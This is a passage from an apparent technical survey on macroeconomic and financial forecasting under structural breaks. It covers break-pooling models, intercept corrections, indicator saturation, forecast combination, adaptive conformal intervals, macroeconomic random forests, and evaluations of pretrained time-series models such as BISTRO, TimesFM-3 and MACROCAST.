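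Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*, tested the method on 23 quarterly US series, forecasting roughly the 15 years to mid-2010. They compared versions with and without a possible future break. In models with one lag, allowing for a break made no significant difference to the accuracy of point forecasts. With four lags, it reduced typical errors by about 0.5% one quarter ahead and 2% four quarters ahead. However, allowing for a break also lowered the average probability density that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, by 0.7% to 8.4% depending on the horizon and number of lags. It widened the forecast distributions, and in most quarters the extra width was unnecessary.

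Models that allow for breaks or drift had a larger advantage over other models after mid-2007. For each series, Bauwens and colleagues compared the best model of this kind with the best of the others. In forecasts one quarter ahead, the break models' typical errors were 16% smaller on average over the last twelve quarters, compared with 2% over the whole test period. But the researchers chose the best models after seeing the results, and they had eight break models to choose from and only five others.

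Future breaks may matter more to people who plan far ahead. Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011) conclude in *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks* that these breaks are a very important source of risk for investors who buy and hold shares for many years.

Hierarchical models are harder to use with many predictors. The Treasury bill model had an intercept and one slope, so B₀ contained only three distinct numbers. With 100 coefficients it would contain 5,050, and seven regimes would provide only seven draws from which to estimate them. A forecaster would have to restrict B₀, for example by assuming that the coefficients vary across regimes independently of one another and by similar amounts.

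### One break in thousands of stocks

A break too small to detect in one series may be obvious in a hundred. Suppose a break shifts the mean of each series by 0.2 standard deviations, up in some and down in others. The forecaster knows the old means and measures how far each series' average has moved since a given date, then divides each movement by its standard error and sums the squares. With one series, this sum takes about 106 months to rise, on average, three standard deviations above the level expected without a break. With 100 independent series it takes about 11 months, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of series and the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

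Smith and Timmermann (2020) used this idea in *Break Risk* to forecast monthly returns on 24,743 US stocks between 1926 and 2015. In their pooled model, each stock has its own intercept and slope on a predictor, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, but the break dates are the same for all stocks. With this ratio as the predictor, they found eight breaks, but when they tested the stocks one at a time, they found no break in 82% of them. They also estimated the pooled model month by month for four common predictors, using only the data an investor would have had at the time. It detected every break within three to eight months of the date estimated from the full sample, with few false alarms.

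Even when the date of a break is found quickly, there are only a few months of data for estimating each stock's new coefficients. Smith and Timmermann therefore shrink the slopes towards zero, using a prior that makes large predictable returns unlikely. They also remove the market's overall movement from the errors, so that the model doesn't count much the same evidence thousands of times. This reduces the average correlation between stocks from 0.82 to 0.16.

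Smith and Timmermann compared their pooled break model's forecasts with the historical average return and with forecasts from a pooled model without breaks, a model that looked for breaks in each stock separately, and a model with gradual drift. With the dividend–price ratio as the predictor, the pooled break model was significantly more accurate than each of these for at least 70% of the stocks. For the market as a whole, its MSFE was 0.52% lower than that of a regime-switching model and 0.30% lower than that of a five-year rolling window. These gains are small, but returns are so hard to predict that even small gains could matter to investors. Smith and Timmermann estimate that the forecasts would have been worth around 2% a year to an investor with moderate risk aversion. But the model did worse than the historical average for most of the 1990s.

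Pooling many targets does not solve the problem of many predictors. A model with four predictors estimated twelve breaks, because the predictors' relations with returns changed at different times. When the dividend–price ratio was the only predictor, its slope seemed stable from 1970 to 1997, but the larger model split those years into four periods and estimated the slope separately in each. The larger model's forecasts did much less well against the historical average than the one-predictor model's did.

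Smith and Timmermann obtained better results by fitting 14 models with one predictor each and averaging their forecasts. For the total market, this reduced the MSFE by 0.82% relative to the historical average. But the averaged forecast was only 0.08% better than an average of 14 forecasts from no-break models of the total market. Most of the gain over the historical average may have come from combining predictors rather than modelling breaks.

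A break may also affect only some of the series. In *Have Risk Premia Vanished?*, Smith and Timmermann find that some breaks affect all stocks while others affect only stocks with certain characteristics, and that some industries react earlier than others. Smith (2019) lets a series enter the new regime only if the break affects it. This method forecast international stock returns more accurately than several benchmarks. A later version also allows the lag between the first and last series affected to be long or short.

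### A regime without precedent

A Markov-switching model must assign every period to one of its existing states. In the two-state example, suppose growth is −8%, roughly the fall in US output in the second quarter of 2020. That is 7.5 standard deviations below the average for a recession and even further below the average for an expansion, so the filter correctly gives recession a probability of almost 100%. But the model's growth forecast for the next quarter is about −0.1%, whereas US output rose by almost 8%.

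Qin and Qu extended their sample to the end of 2024 and replaced any value outside its 1972–2019 range with the nearest historical extreme. Without this cap, a few pandemic observations could have dominated the estimates. With it, their model dated the recession to the first two quarters of 2020, close to the NBER's dates. Capping works for identifying recessions because a very large fall is only slightly stronger evidence of a recession than a large one. But it removes information that a forecaster would need to estimate the size of the fall or the rebound.

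The model also estimated a zero probability of recession from mid-2020 to the end of 2024, including during the inflation surge of 2022–23. This was correct about recession, but the model's states would not show whether inflation had started to respond differently to its predictors. Adding a third state for the pandemic would not help much either, because its coefficients would depend on a handful of quarters and a single episode cannot show how often such a state returns.

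A hierarchical model can produce a new regime unlike any earlier one, but it can also adjust too little to data from that regime. If past regimes had means averaging 2, the mean now jumps to 6, and the error variance is 1, the average forecast depends on how much the past means differed from one another.

| Periods since the break | Forecast if past means had a standard deviation of 0.5 | Forecast if it was 2 |
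|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 36 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

With the narrower distribution, the forecast is still too low by 2 after four periods, although a plain average of those four observations would be unbiased. Pesaran and colleagues similarly found that when their prior was too tight, the common distribution allowed too little variation and the regimes' coefficients clustered around their average. A distribution with fatter tails would pull an extreme regime less strongly towards the average, but a handful of past regimes provides almost no evidence of how fat the tails should be.

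Pooling across series depends less on history because it uses evidence from many series at the same time. But it mainly helps to date a break, and in March 2020 the date was obvious. Forecasters didn't know how much each coefficient had changed, and Smith and Timmermann's prior would have pulled every slope towards zero. Their data end in 2015 and those of Pesaran and colleagues in 2002, so neither study tested its method on the pandemic.

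## Can forecasts be corrected without modelling each coefficient's change?

Forecasts can be corrected without modelling each coefficient's change if the main change is in the target's average level. The forecaster can add recent errors back to the forecast or start from the latest observation, which means estimating one number instead of a hundred coefficients. Both methods add noise, and neither corrects for a changed slope. Averaging different models and adjusting the forecast's range can limit the damage from unidentified breaks.

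### Adding back the latest error

Suppose a location shift of size d occurred before the forecast, and the model is otherwise right. Its latest error is the shift plus that period's noise, d + u_T. An intercept correction adds this error to the next forecast, so the next error becomes

$$(d + u_{T+1}) - (d + u_T) = u_{T+1} - u_T$$

The correction removes the bias but counts the noise twice. If the noise is independent over time with variance s², the MSFE is 2s² whether or not a shift occurred. Without the correction it is s² + d², where d is the size of the shift. The correction therefore lowers the MSFE only if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise, and it doubles the MSFE if nothing has shifted.

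Correcting by the average of the last four errors adds less variance than the full correction but responds more slowly to a shift. With s = 1 and no shift, the MSFE is 1.25. One period after a shift of 2, only one of the four errors contains the shift, and the MSFE is 3.5, compared with 2 for the full correction and 5 for none. Four periods after the shift, it falls to 1.25.

When there are many predictors, the correction adds much less to the MSFE than re-estimating the coefficients does. In the earlier example with 440 months of data and a break 40 months ago, averaging the 40 errors since the break adds about 0.025. Re-estimating the coefficients with the lasso on the same 40 months would add about 0.58.

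When a slope changes, adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast helps only if the predictor is persistent enough. If the coefficient on a predictor with mean 0 and variance 1 changes by δ, the model's errors contain δ times the predictor. The correction replaces this term with δ times the predictor's latest change. The term's contribution to mean squared error falls by 80% if the predictor's autocorrelation is 0.9, but doubles if the autocorrelation is 0.

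Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, compare ways of correcting forecasts several periods ahead. Suppose each value of the target includes half of the previous value, and the intercept has risen by 1. The forecast for four periods ahead should then rise by 1.875. Adding the latest forecast error at every step achieves this on average. Adding it only at the first step raises the forecast by 0.125, and adding it once to the final forecast raises it by 1. Tapering the correction over the four steps raises the forecast by between 0.125 and 1.875.

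The variance that correction adds to the forecast error also grows with the horizon. If nothing has shifted and the noise variance is 1, correcting every step raises the four-period MSFE from 1.33 to 4.84.

Since mid-2021, the Bank of England's average forecast error has been nearly two percentage points for inflation and almost three for wage growth. The MSFE is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, so correcting the forecasts for these average errors would have cut it by nearly 4 for inflation and almost 9 for wage growth. A forecaster at the time could not have achieved the full reduction, because nobody knew the averages in advance.

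### Starting from the latest observation

A forecaster can also subtract last period's equation from the next one. The intercept drops out, and the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = y_T + b'(x_T - x_{T-1})$$

One period ahead, this gives the same forecast as adding the original model's latest error to its forecast. A simpler version also drops the predictors and forecasts no change.

*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) applies differencing to models that pull a series towards a long-run level. Suppose a series closes 20% of its gap from that level each quarter, the noise variance is 1, and the level rises by 10. A model that still uses the old level underforecasts growth by 2 every quarter until someone updates the level. The table gives the MSFE of three forecasts of the next quarter's growth.

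| Forecast | No shift | Quarter of the shift | Following quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Differenced model | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Latest growth rate | 2.44 | 6.44 | 2.60 |

None of the three forecasts predicts the shift, and the two robust ones do worst in the quarter when it happens. They recover one quarter later, but the unchanged model does not. Clements and Hendry explain that the latest growth rate already reflects the new parameters and any variables the model leaves out, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what they are.

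In their 1996 paper they cite Grayham Mizon's study of UK wages, prices and unemployment, which used models estimated on data up to the second quarter of 1979. In forecasts for the 1980s, models with long-run relations tended to fail badly, and only a model in differences performed satisfactorily.

The latest observation can also mislead. When US output rebounded in the third quarter of 2020, a forecast that repeated the previous quarter's growth rate would have missed by about 16 percentage points. If statisticians tend to revise first estimates upwards, a model estimated on revised data but run on first estimates will make errors that look like a location shift, even in a stable economy.

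### A dummy for every date

Intercept corrections treat the latest errors as a lasting shift. Indicator saturation first tests which past errors belong to a shift and which were isolated. An impulse indicator is a dummy variable that equals 1 in a single period, so it absorbs an outlier. A step indicator equals 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, so its coefficient measures a location shift. The forecaster creates an indicator for almost every date and uses a selection procedure to choose which to keep.

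With 100 months of data, the indicators alone use up nearly all the observations. The simplest solution is to add half of them, keep those that are statistically significant, repeat this with the other half, and then test the indicators kept from both halves together. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, use the software Autometrics, which searches over many blocks and alternately expands and contracts the set of candidate variables. The blocks can also contain ordinary predictors, so the candidates can outnumber the observations.

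A strict significance level keeps false discoveries rare but delays the detection of shifts. If none of the 540 candidates (440 dates and 100 predictors) matters, a 0.1% level keeps about half a candidate on average, and a 5% level keeps 27. At the 0.1% level, a shift of one noise standard deviation takes about 11 months on average to become significant, and a shift twice as large takes about three.

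In the earlier example, where the mean rose from 2 to 6 after 80 periods, a step indicator at the right date would move the forecast from 2.8 to about 6. But finding the shifts does not always improve the forecast. Castle and colleagues modelled monthly UK GDP from January 2019 to December 2020, a period that included the first pandemic lockdowns. Their procedure selected three impulse and four step indicators at the 0.1% level. The model's typical in-sample error fell to 0.2%, close to its value in calmer years, but its forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were much worse than those of a model with only an intercept and the previous month's GDP.

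Seven indicators in 24 months may have overfitted the data. Castle and colleagues also suspect that the lockdowns changed the dynamics. If a series has a constant intercept of 1 and the coefficient on its last value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its mean rises from 2 to 5. If the latest value is 3, the next should be about 3.4, but a model with the new mean and the old coefficient would forecast 4.

The model without indicators happened to avoid this problem. When a model does not account for a location shift, least squares tends to push the coefficient on the last value towards 1, so the forecast stays close to the latest observation, much as it does after differencing.

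As a remedy, Castle and colleagues multiply each selected step by the previous value of the target, add these products to the model, and select again. They report that this can markedly improve forecasts after a change in dynamics. The procedure extends to other predictors, but the number of candidates grows quickly. With 100 predictors, three selected steps give 300 products, and allowing every slope to change in any of 440 months would give 44,000.

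### A Bayesian version

Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, replace the significance tests with probabilities. Their prior gives each possible step some probability of being exactly zero. Among nonzero steps, it makes very small ones unlikely but shrinks large ones very little. By default, the method keeps a step if its probability of being nonzero, given the data, is above 50%.

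Simulations compared this method with the established block search, run at the 1% level, and with a version of the lasso. Each simulated data set had ten series of 30 periods, with 300 observations and 270 possible steps. The shifts ranged from 0.5 to 10 standard deviations of the noise.

When only four series had a break, the Bayesian method and the block search were about equally accurate, and both were far better than the lasso. The Bayesian method found slightly fewer of the true breaks, but a larger share of the breaks it reported were real. When eight series had breaks, four of them with two each, the block search missed many more, even when the shifts exceeded three standard deviations. The Bayesian method remained accurate, and for most break sizes more than half of its false alarms were within one period of a true break.

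Konrad and colleagues tested detection, so their results do not show whether the Bayesian method forecasts better. Steps that start in neighbouring periods are almost identical, which makes the exact date of a shift hard to recover. The method can therefore report a window of up to three periods, although it requires a higher probability for a longer window. It also leaves out a step in the final period, because a shift that has lasted one period looks the same as an outlier. Yet a forecaster most needs to know whether to apply an intercept correction when a shift may have just begun.

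### When averaging insures against a break

If different models fail at different times, averaging their forecasts limits the resulting errors. Clements and Hendry's 2010 paper analyses a target that depends on two predictors when each model uses only one. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated, both have coefficients of 1, and the predictors and the noise each have a variance of 1. The mean of the second predictor then rises by 2. This rise enters the second model's forecast but not the first's.

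| Forecast | MSFE before the shift | MSFE after the shift | MSFE if the target's own intercept rises by 2 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Second model | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

After the shift in the predictor, the average is slightly worse than the second model but much better than the first. A forecaster who picked one model at random, not knowing which predictor would shift, would have an expected MSFE of 4. In general, if a break adds a bias of d to a share q of the models, it adds qd² to the expected MSFE of a randomly chosen model but only q²d² to that of the average. If the break affects a quarter of the models, averaging removes three-quarters of the expected increase in MSFE.

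The last column is different because both models miss the same shift. Averaging still reduces the MSFE by 0.5, as it did before the shift, because it removes only noise. Adding more models of the same kind would not remove their common bias.

In this example, a single model with both predictors would have an MSFE of 1 before and after the first shift. Averaging is more attractive when there are too many predictors to estimate together, but the choice of models still matters. Nine candidate predictors give 512 possible models. If four of the predictors matter, only 32 models contain all four, and the others may dilute the average. Clements and Hendry recommend first removing many of the irrelevant predictors, and including differenced and intercept-corrected versions of the models in the average.

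Stock and Watson studied the US recession of 2001. Building permits and consumer confidence largely failed to signal it, while stock market indicators did better than expected. Hardly anyone could have known beforehand which indicator to trust, yet combining forecasts from individual indicators reduced the MSFE for output growth by only about 5% between early 1999 and the third quarter of 2002, compared with a model that used only past growth.

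### Weights for a changing network of forecasters

Equal weights ignore differences in accuracy and the extent to which forecasters make the same mistakes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors and ι is a column of ones, the weights that minimise the MSFE are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}$$

These weights can be very sensitive to the correlation between forecasters' errors. If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the more accurate one gets a weight of 0.99. If the correlation rises to 0.9, that weight rises to 1.60 and the other falls to −0.60. A crisis that makes forecasters' errors more correlated can therefore change the best weights a great deal.

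With 57 forecasters, Σ contains 1,653 variances and covariances. Tae-Hwy Lee and Ekaterina Seregina estimate weights for this case in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, whose use of factors with down-weighted older data an earlier section described. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the factors behind the shared errors, and subtract their effect from each forecaster's errors.
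2. Estimate the network of links among the remaining errors in each regime. Two forecasters have a link if their errors still move together after allowing for everyone else's. One penalty sets weak links to zero, and another discourages the links from changing between regimes.
3. Combine the factors and the network into an estimate of Σ⁻¹.
4. Calculate the weights from the formula above.

The second penalty controls how similar the networks are across regimes. When it is zero, the forecaster estimates each regime's network separately, and a large value makes the networks nearly identical. Regimes can either start at estimated break dates or recur. When they recur, the regime depends on whether the target is above its average over the previous year.

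Lee and Seregina applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using 57 forecasters for output growth, 59 for inflation and 46 for unemployment. They estimated the weights on windows of 30 to 50 quarters. For growth and inflation, the regime-dependent weights were among the statistically best methods in most cases. For unemployment, which had no strong breaks, weights that ignored regimes did better. Weights based on recurring regimes did better than weights based on dated breaks for inflation and unemployment.

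They also combined 125 forecasts of US monthly series, with each forecast based on a different predictor. Modelling regimes significantly improved forecasts of two price indices and unemployment, but not of industrial production. But a simple model based on the target's own past values also ranked among the best methods.

Lee and Seregina's tuning procedure picks the setting that worked best on past data, which may not work best for the next forecast. Their method may therefore not beat weights based only on data after a break, although they argue that it must because the procedure could have chosen that option. In the simulations in the paper's 2022 version, modelling the break significantly reduced the MSFE when combining 24 models. The break came halfway through the first estimation window, so a fair amount of data from the new regime was available to estimate the weights.

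### Intervals that respond to misses

When a forecaster can't correct the central forecast, they can still adapt the range around it. Conformal prediction builds a 90% interval by finding the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed, then adding that amount to the new forecast for the upper limit and subtracting it for the lower. This works if new errors resemble old ones, and a break stops them from doing so.

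In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the percentage after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and α_t the rate used to build the interval in period t. Let m_t equal 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - m_t)$$

where η sets the speed. With η = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α_t by 0.005, which narrows it. Nine hits offset one miss, so α_t is stable on average only if the intervals miss 10% of the time.

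The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If α_t falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If α_t reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The rate therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1, which means that over T periods

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, however many breaks it contains and however poor the model is, but it is weak in short samples. With η = 0.05 and 200 months of data, it allows a miss rate from 0.5% to 19.5%. With 1,000 months, the range is about 8% to 12%.

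The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, so misses can cluster just after a break. It also doesn't limit the width of the intervals, so a method could satisfy it by alternating between infinite and empty ones. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's mean shifts by 3. The old 90% interval now misses 91% of the time. With η = 0.005, about 22 consecutive misses would bring α_t close to zero, while with η = 0.05, three would make the interval infinite.

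Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of four stocks. Over 500-day stretches, its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while the coverage of intervals with a fixed α was sometimes far from it. The method suits daily data because a few dozen misses take only weeks, whereas in quarterly data they could take years.

After a location shift, it helps to correct the forecast before adjusting its interval. In the example with a shift of 3, an interval centred on the old forecast has to extend 4.28 in each direction to cover 90% of outcomes. An intercept correction based on the latest error reduces this to 2.33, even though it doubles the variance of the noise.

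## Do machine learning and pretrained models adapt better?

Flexible models can adapt better than linear ones when a new regime resembles something in their training data. On US macroeconomic data, their gains have mostly been small, and very few tests combine many predictors with a recent structural break. One argument for these models is that some apparent breaks may come from a stable but nonlinear relation.

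### Instability from a missing condition

A stable relation can look unstable if the forecaster's equation omits a condition that the relation depends on. Suppose a predictor's slope is 1 when the economy is running hot and 0 otherwise. If 60% of months were hot before 1985 and 20% have been since, separate regressions for the two periods would give slopes of about 0.6 and 0.2. A test could therefore indicate a structural break in 1985, although the relation never changed. A forecaster who knew the condition could estimate both slopes from the full history and switch between them immediately.

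Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, treats unexplained change over time as a last resort. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. If it flattened because the economy became more open to trade, a single interaction term with imports or exports would capture the change far more efficiently than a coefficient that drifts freely as a random walk. It would also help forecast changes in the coefficient, which a random walk cannot do.

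He also points out that researchers often fit threshold models, breaks and drift separately to the same data. Each method tends to find the kind of change it was designed to detect.

### How the macroeconomic random forest works

Goulet Coulombe's macroeconomic random forest keeps a small linear equation but lets its coefficients depend on a large set of observed conditions, S:

$$y_{t+1} = x_t'\beta_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad \beta_t = F(S_t)$$

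F is an average over many decision trees. To grow a tree, the algorithm starts with the whole sample and looks for the condition j and cut-off c that best divide it in two:

$$\min_{j,\,c}\left[\min_{\beta_1}\sum_{t:\,S_{jt}\le c}\left(y_{t+1}-x_t'\beta_1\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2+\min_{\beta_2}\sum_{t:\,S_{jt}>c}\left(y_{t+1}-x_t'\beta_2\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2\right]$$

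The algorithm fits one ridge regression on each side of the cut-off, then splits each side again in the same way until only small groups, called leaves, remain. The date is one of the candidate conditions for a split, so a tree can combine structural breaks with thresholds. For example, it might split first at the adoption of inflation targeting, then split only the earlier years by whether output was above or below its normal level.

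A single tree with many splits fits noise, so the forest grows each tree on a random selection of two-year blocks, tries only a random subset of the conditions at each split, and averages the coefficients across trees.

In effect, the forest weights past observations by how similar their conditions were to today's, while the windows and weights in earlier sections depend on the observations' age. Suppose each leaf holds 20 of 200 quarters, and a quarter from 1974 falls in the same leaf as the current one in 40% of the trees. Its weight is 0.4/20, or 0.02, which is four times the equal weight of 1/200.

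Most predictors enter the forest as conditions, so they don't each need a coefficient. Goulet Coulombe used 248 US series, whose lags and averages give roughly a thousand candidate conditions. The linear part of one version of the forest had only five coefficients: an intercept, two lags of the target and two factors.

### How well did the forest forecast?

In one simulation, a series followed a threshold model for the first half of the sample and a plain autoregression afterwards. With a sample of 150 periods, the forest was the most accurate method overall, although a rolling window matched it for forecasts one period ahead. When the coefficients never changed, an autoregression with constant coefficients was best, but the forest's typical error was usually less than 10% above the lowest achievable.

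Goulet Coulombe then forecast US GDP, unemployment, consumer prices, the one-year Treasury rate and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The test covered 2003 to 2014, with horizons of one to eight quarters and a four-lag autoregression as the benchmark. He reports gains for almost all variables and horizons. The version with two factors forecast the 2008 downturn in GDP and the rise in unemployment very accurately. In its unemployment equation, the influence of forward-looking indicators, such as housing starts, nearly doubled before every recession, including the 2008 increase, which the forest predicted from earlier data.

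This is the same 48-quarter period as in his ridge-regression study, and it contains only one recession. The forest did well because familiar warning signs preceded that recession, so the result provides little evidence of how the forest would perform in an unprecedented regime.

Missing conditions did not explain all the instability either. In the inflation equations, the unemployment coefficient varied over the business cycle and was extremely weak after recessions, but it had also declined since the 1980s. Inflation's long-run mean and persistence drifted slowly, and only the passage of time explained this drift in the forest.

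### Conditions outside the observed range

In a standard random forest, each leaf predicts the average of its past outcomes. If inflation never exceeded 5% in the sample, the forest cannot forecast 10%. It also needs many small steps to approximate a straight line, which uses up data.

Adding a linear equation to each leaf lets a forest forecast values outside the range in its sample, but the coefficients are still estimated from past data. Suppose each 1% rise in energy prices adds 0.02 percentage points to inflation, or 0.04 points if the total rise exceeds 50%. If the sample contains no rise that large, the forest would predict that a 60% rise adds 1.2 points to inflation, when the true effect is 2.4 points.

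A tree also has very little data from a new regime. If a break occurred ten quarters ago, a split at that date leaves at most ten observations for estimating five coefficients, and fewer in trees that omit some blocks. With a thousand candidate conditions and about 200 quarters, several conditions may divide the past equally well but imply different coefficients for the new regime.

### How pretrained models respond to a break

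A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, is a neural network trained on a large collection of series. The forecaster gives it the recent history of a new series (the context), and it produces forecasts without re-estimating any parameters. Most of these models are transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

Chen and Wang show that a simple transformer's forecast is a weighted sum over past observations. The weight on the observation i periods ago is

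$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}$$

where the score s depends on how that observation compares with the latest one. Training fixes the rule for calculating scores, but the scores themselves change with the context.

In the earlier example, the target's mean rose from 2 to 6 for the last 20 of 100 periods. If observations near the latest value score 3 points higher than the others, each one gets about 20 times as much weight. The weighted average is 5.3, compared with 2.8 for the full sample. Real models stack many such steps and transform the data between them.

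After a single observation of 6, the model's prediction of whether the jump will last reflects what usually followed similar jumps in its training data. The hierarchical models in an earlier section also use past regimes to estimate new ones, but a pretrained model draws on far more series. Chen and Wang caution, however, that adapting the weights to the context does not specify how the underlying process changes.

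The training data may also be a poor guide to economic breaks. Economics and finance made up about 0.1% of the data used to train MOIRAI, a well-known pretrained model, while energy made up 60%, according to a Bank for International Settlements presentation (BIS, 2026).

### Can they use many predictors?

Some pretrained models accept other series alongside the target. MOIRAI can take up to 128. TimesFM-3, which Google Research released in August 2026, alternates between comparing dates and comparing series. Adding a predictor to these models doesn't add a coefficient to estimate, so a forecaster could in principle use 100 predictors with only 40 months of data from a new regime.

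A model may accept predictors without making good use of them. *BISTRO* (BIS, 2026) reports that MOIRAI's forecasts of US inflation were the same under four different paths for oil prices. The BIS then trained MOIRAI further on macroeconomic data to create the BISTRO model, whose forecasts did respond to oil prices. Larger price rises had a more than proportional effect.

BISTRO's forecasts can also depend heavily on how much history the forecaster supplies. Given the actual path of inflation and a context covering only 2011–22, BISTRO predicted that US interest rates would stay near zero, because rates had barely responded to inflation in those years. With a context starting in 1986, it predicted a sharp rise. The forecaster therefore still has to choose a window, even with no coefficients to estimate.

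*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 with two predictors that indicated the month of the year. The model's average error rose in seven of eight settings, although the predictors should have helped it forecast seasonal series.

### Could the models have seen the test data?

A test on past data is unreliable if the model saw the outcomes during training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines 22 pretrained models. According to Ebrahim and colleagues' summary of the paper, only about 6% of the 401 data sets used to evaluate these models had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the mean percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

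A second problem is that statistical agencies revise economic data, so a model trained on revised figures has learned from information that forecasters did not have at the time.

BISTRO's training data included the period covered by its best-known result. In forecasts from June 2021, a one-lag autoregression predicted that US inflation would return to its average, while BISTRO correctly predicted a more persistent rise. The BIS argues that a model that had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge perfectly. It also notes that the training data contained monthly rather than annual inflation, and that the series was unlabelled. Partial memorisation could still have helped, and the training data probably also included the same surge in other countries.

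The BIS also tested BISTRO on 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which it had kept out of the training data. BISTRO beat the autoregression in most cases, with the largest gains at longer horizons. However, the training data included years after each of the first three periods. Only 2023–24 came after all the training data, and in that period BISTRO made unusually large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

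### A test with the data available at the time

In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) designed a model to avoid both problems. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, some with sudden steps or switches between two regimes. For each month of the test, they then trained it further on data simulated or resampled from the figures published by that date. This second stage takes about nine minutes on a modern graphics processor and updates MACROCAST's parameters, whereas those of the other pretrained models stay fixed.

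The forecasts cover 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024. The table shows each model's typical error divided by that of a one-lag autoregression, for the median series.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Moirai2 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
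| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregression by about 3% one month ahead and 0.5% a year ahead. It did much better for employment, where its typical errors were 25% smaller one month ahead and 10% smaller a year ahead. No model reliably improved forecasts of stock market series. Chronos-2 came out in 2025, so its training data could have included the entire test period.

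Carriero and colleagues also tracked accuracy over time and found that MACROCAST's largest gains came around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 financial crisis. In 2022–23, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steadily, its forecasts of the policy rate were much worse than the autoregression's. Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts for January to June 2020, so the test doesn't show how accurate the model would have been at the start of the pandemic.

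Other studies report better results for pretrained models in unstable periods. Carriero and colleagues cite work by Guerron-Quintana and coauthors in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian VAR on small, medium and large sets of US variables, with the biggest advantage in crises. This is the closest test of a pretrained model with many predictors under instability, but Chronos-2's training data may have included those crises. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon and Susnjak, 2025) found that pretrained models became less accurate during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models, though it used no additional predictors. *Position* (2026) proposes recovery speed as the main measure of adaptability, defined as the number of observations a model needs after a break before its error returns to normal.

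### Artificial breaks and new data

Simulated data avoid the risk that a model was trained on the outcomes. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' designs, the level of a series jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise, between 7 and 60 periods before the forecast. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods, and its prediction intervals were much better. Its 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of outcomes. The classical intervals were about twice as wide and contained 97% or more, because the jump had inflated the estimated variance.

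None of the classical methods modelled breaks explicitly, so adding a step indicator to them might have closed much of the gap. TimesFM-3 may also have been trained on artificial series with similar jumps. In another design, a series levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 periods, and two other pretrained models also predicted large falls.

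Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using data from the 20 years to December 2024. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in November 2023, before the forecast period. Its average scaled error was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for automatically selected autoregressive models, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error, including short-term interest rates, where it extended the cuts of 2024 much too far.

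The test used a single forecast date. It also gave TimesFM-3 only the past values of each target, so it doesn't show whether the model can use many predictors. More tests of this kind should become possible as new data arrive. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) lists two benchmarks, TS-Arena and Impermanent, that update their test data over time.

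## How can methods be compared when their accuracy changes over time?

Forecasters can track the difference between two methods' errors over time and report crisis periods separately. A single average over a long period can hide a change in the more accurate method, and a few crisis months can determine which method ranks higher.

### What one average can hide

In an out-of-sample comparison, a researcher replays history. Each method forecasts each period using only earlier data, and the researcher records the errors, which exposes methods that merely overfit the past. Let d_t be the first method's squared error in period t minus the second's, so that a positive value favours the second. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of whether the average difference is zero:

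$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{P}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here P is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the average difference, and σ̂² estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation over time. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

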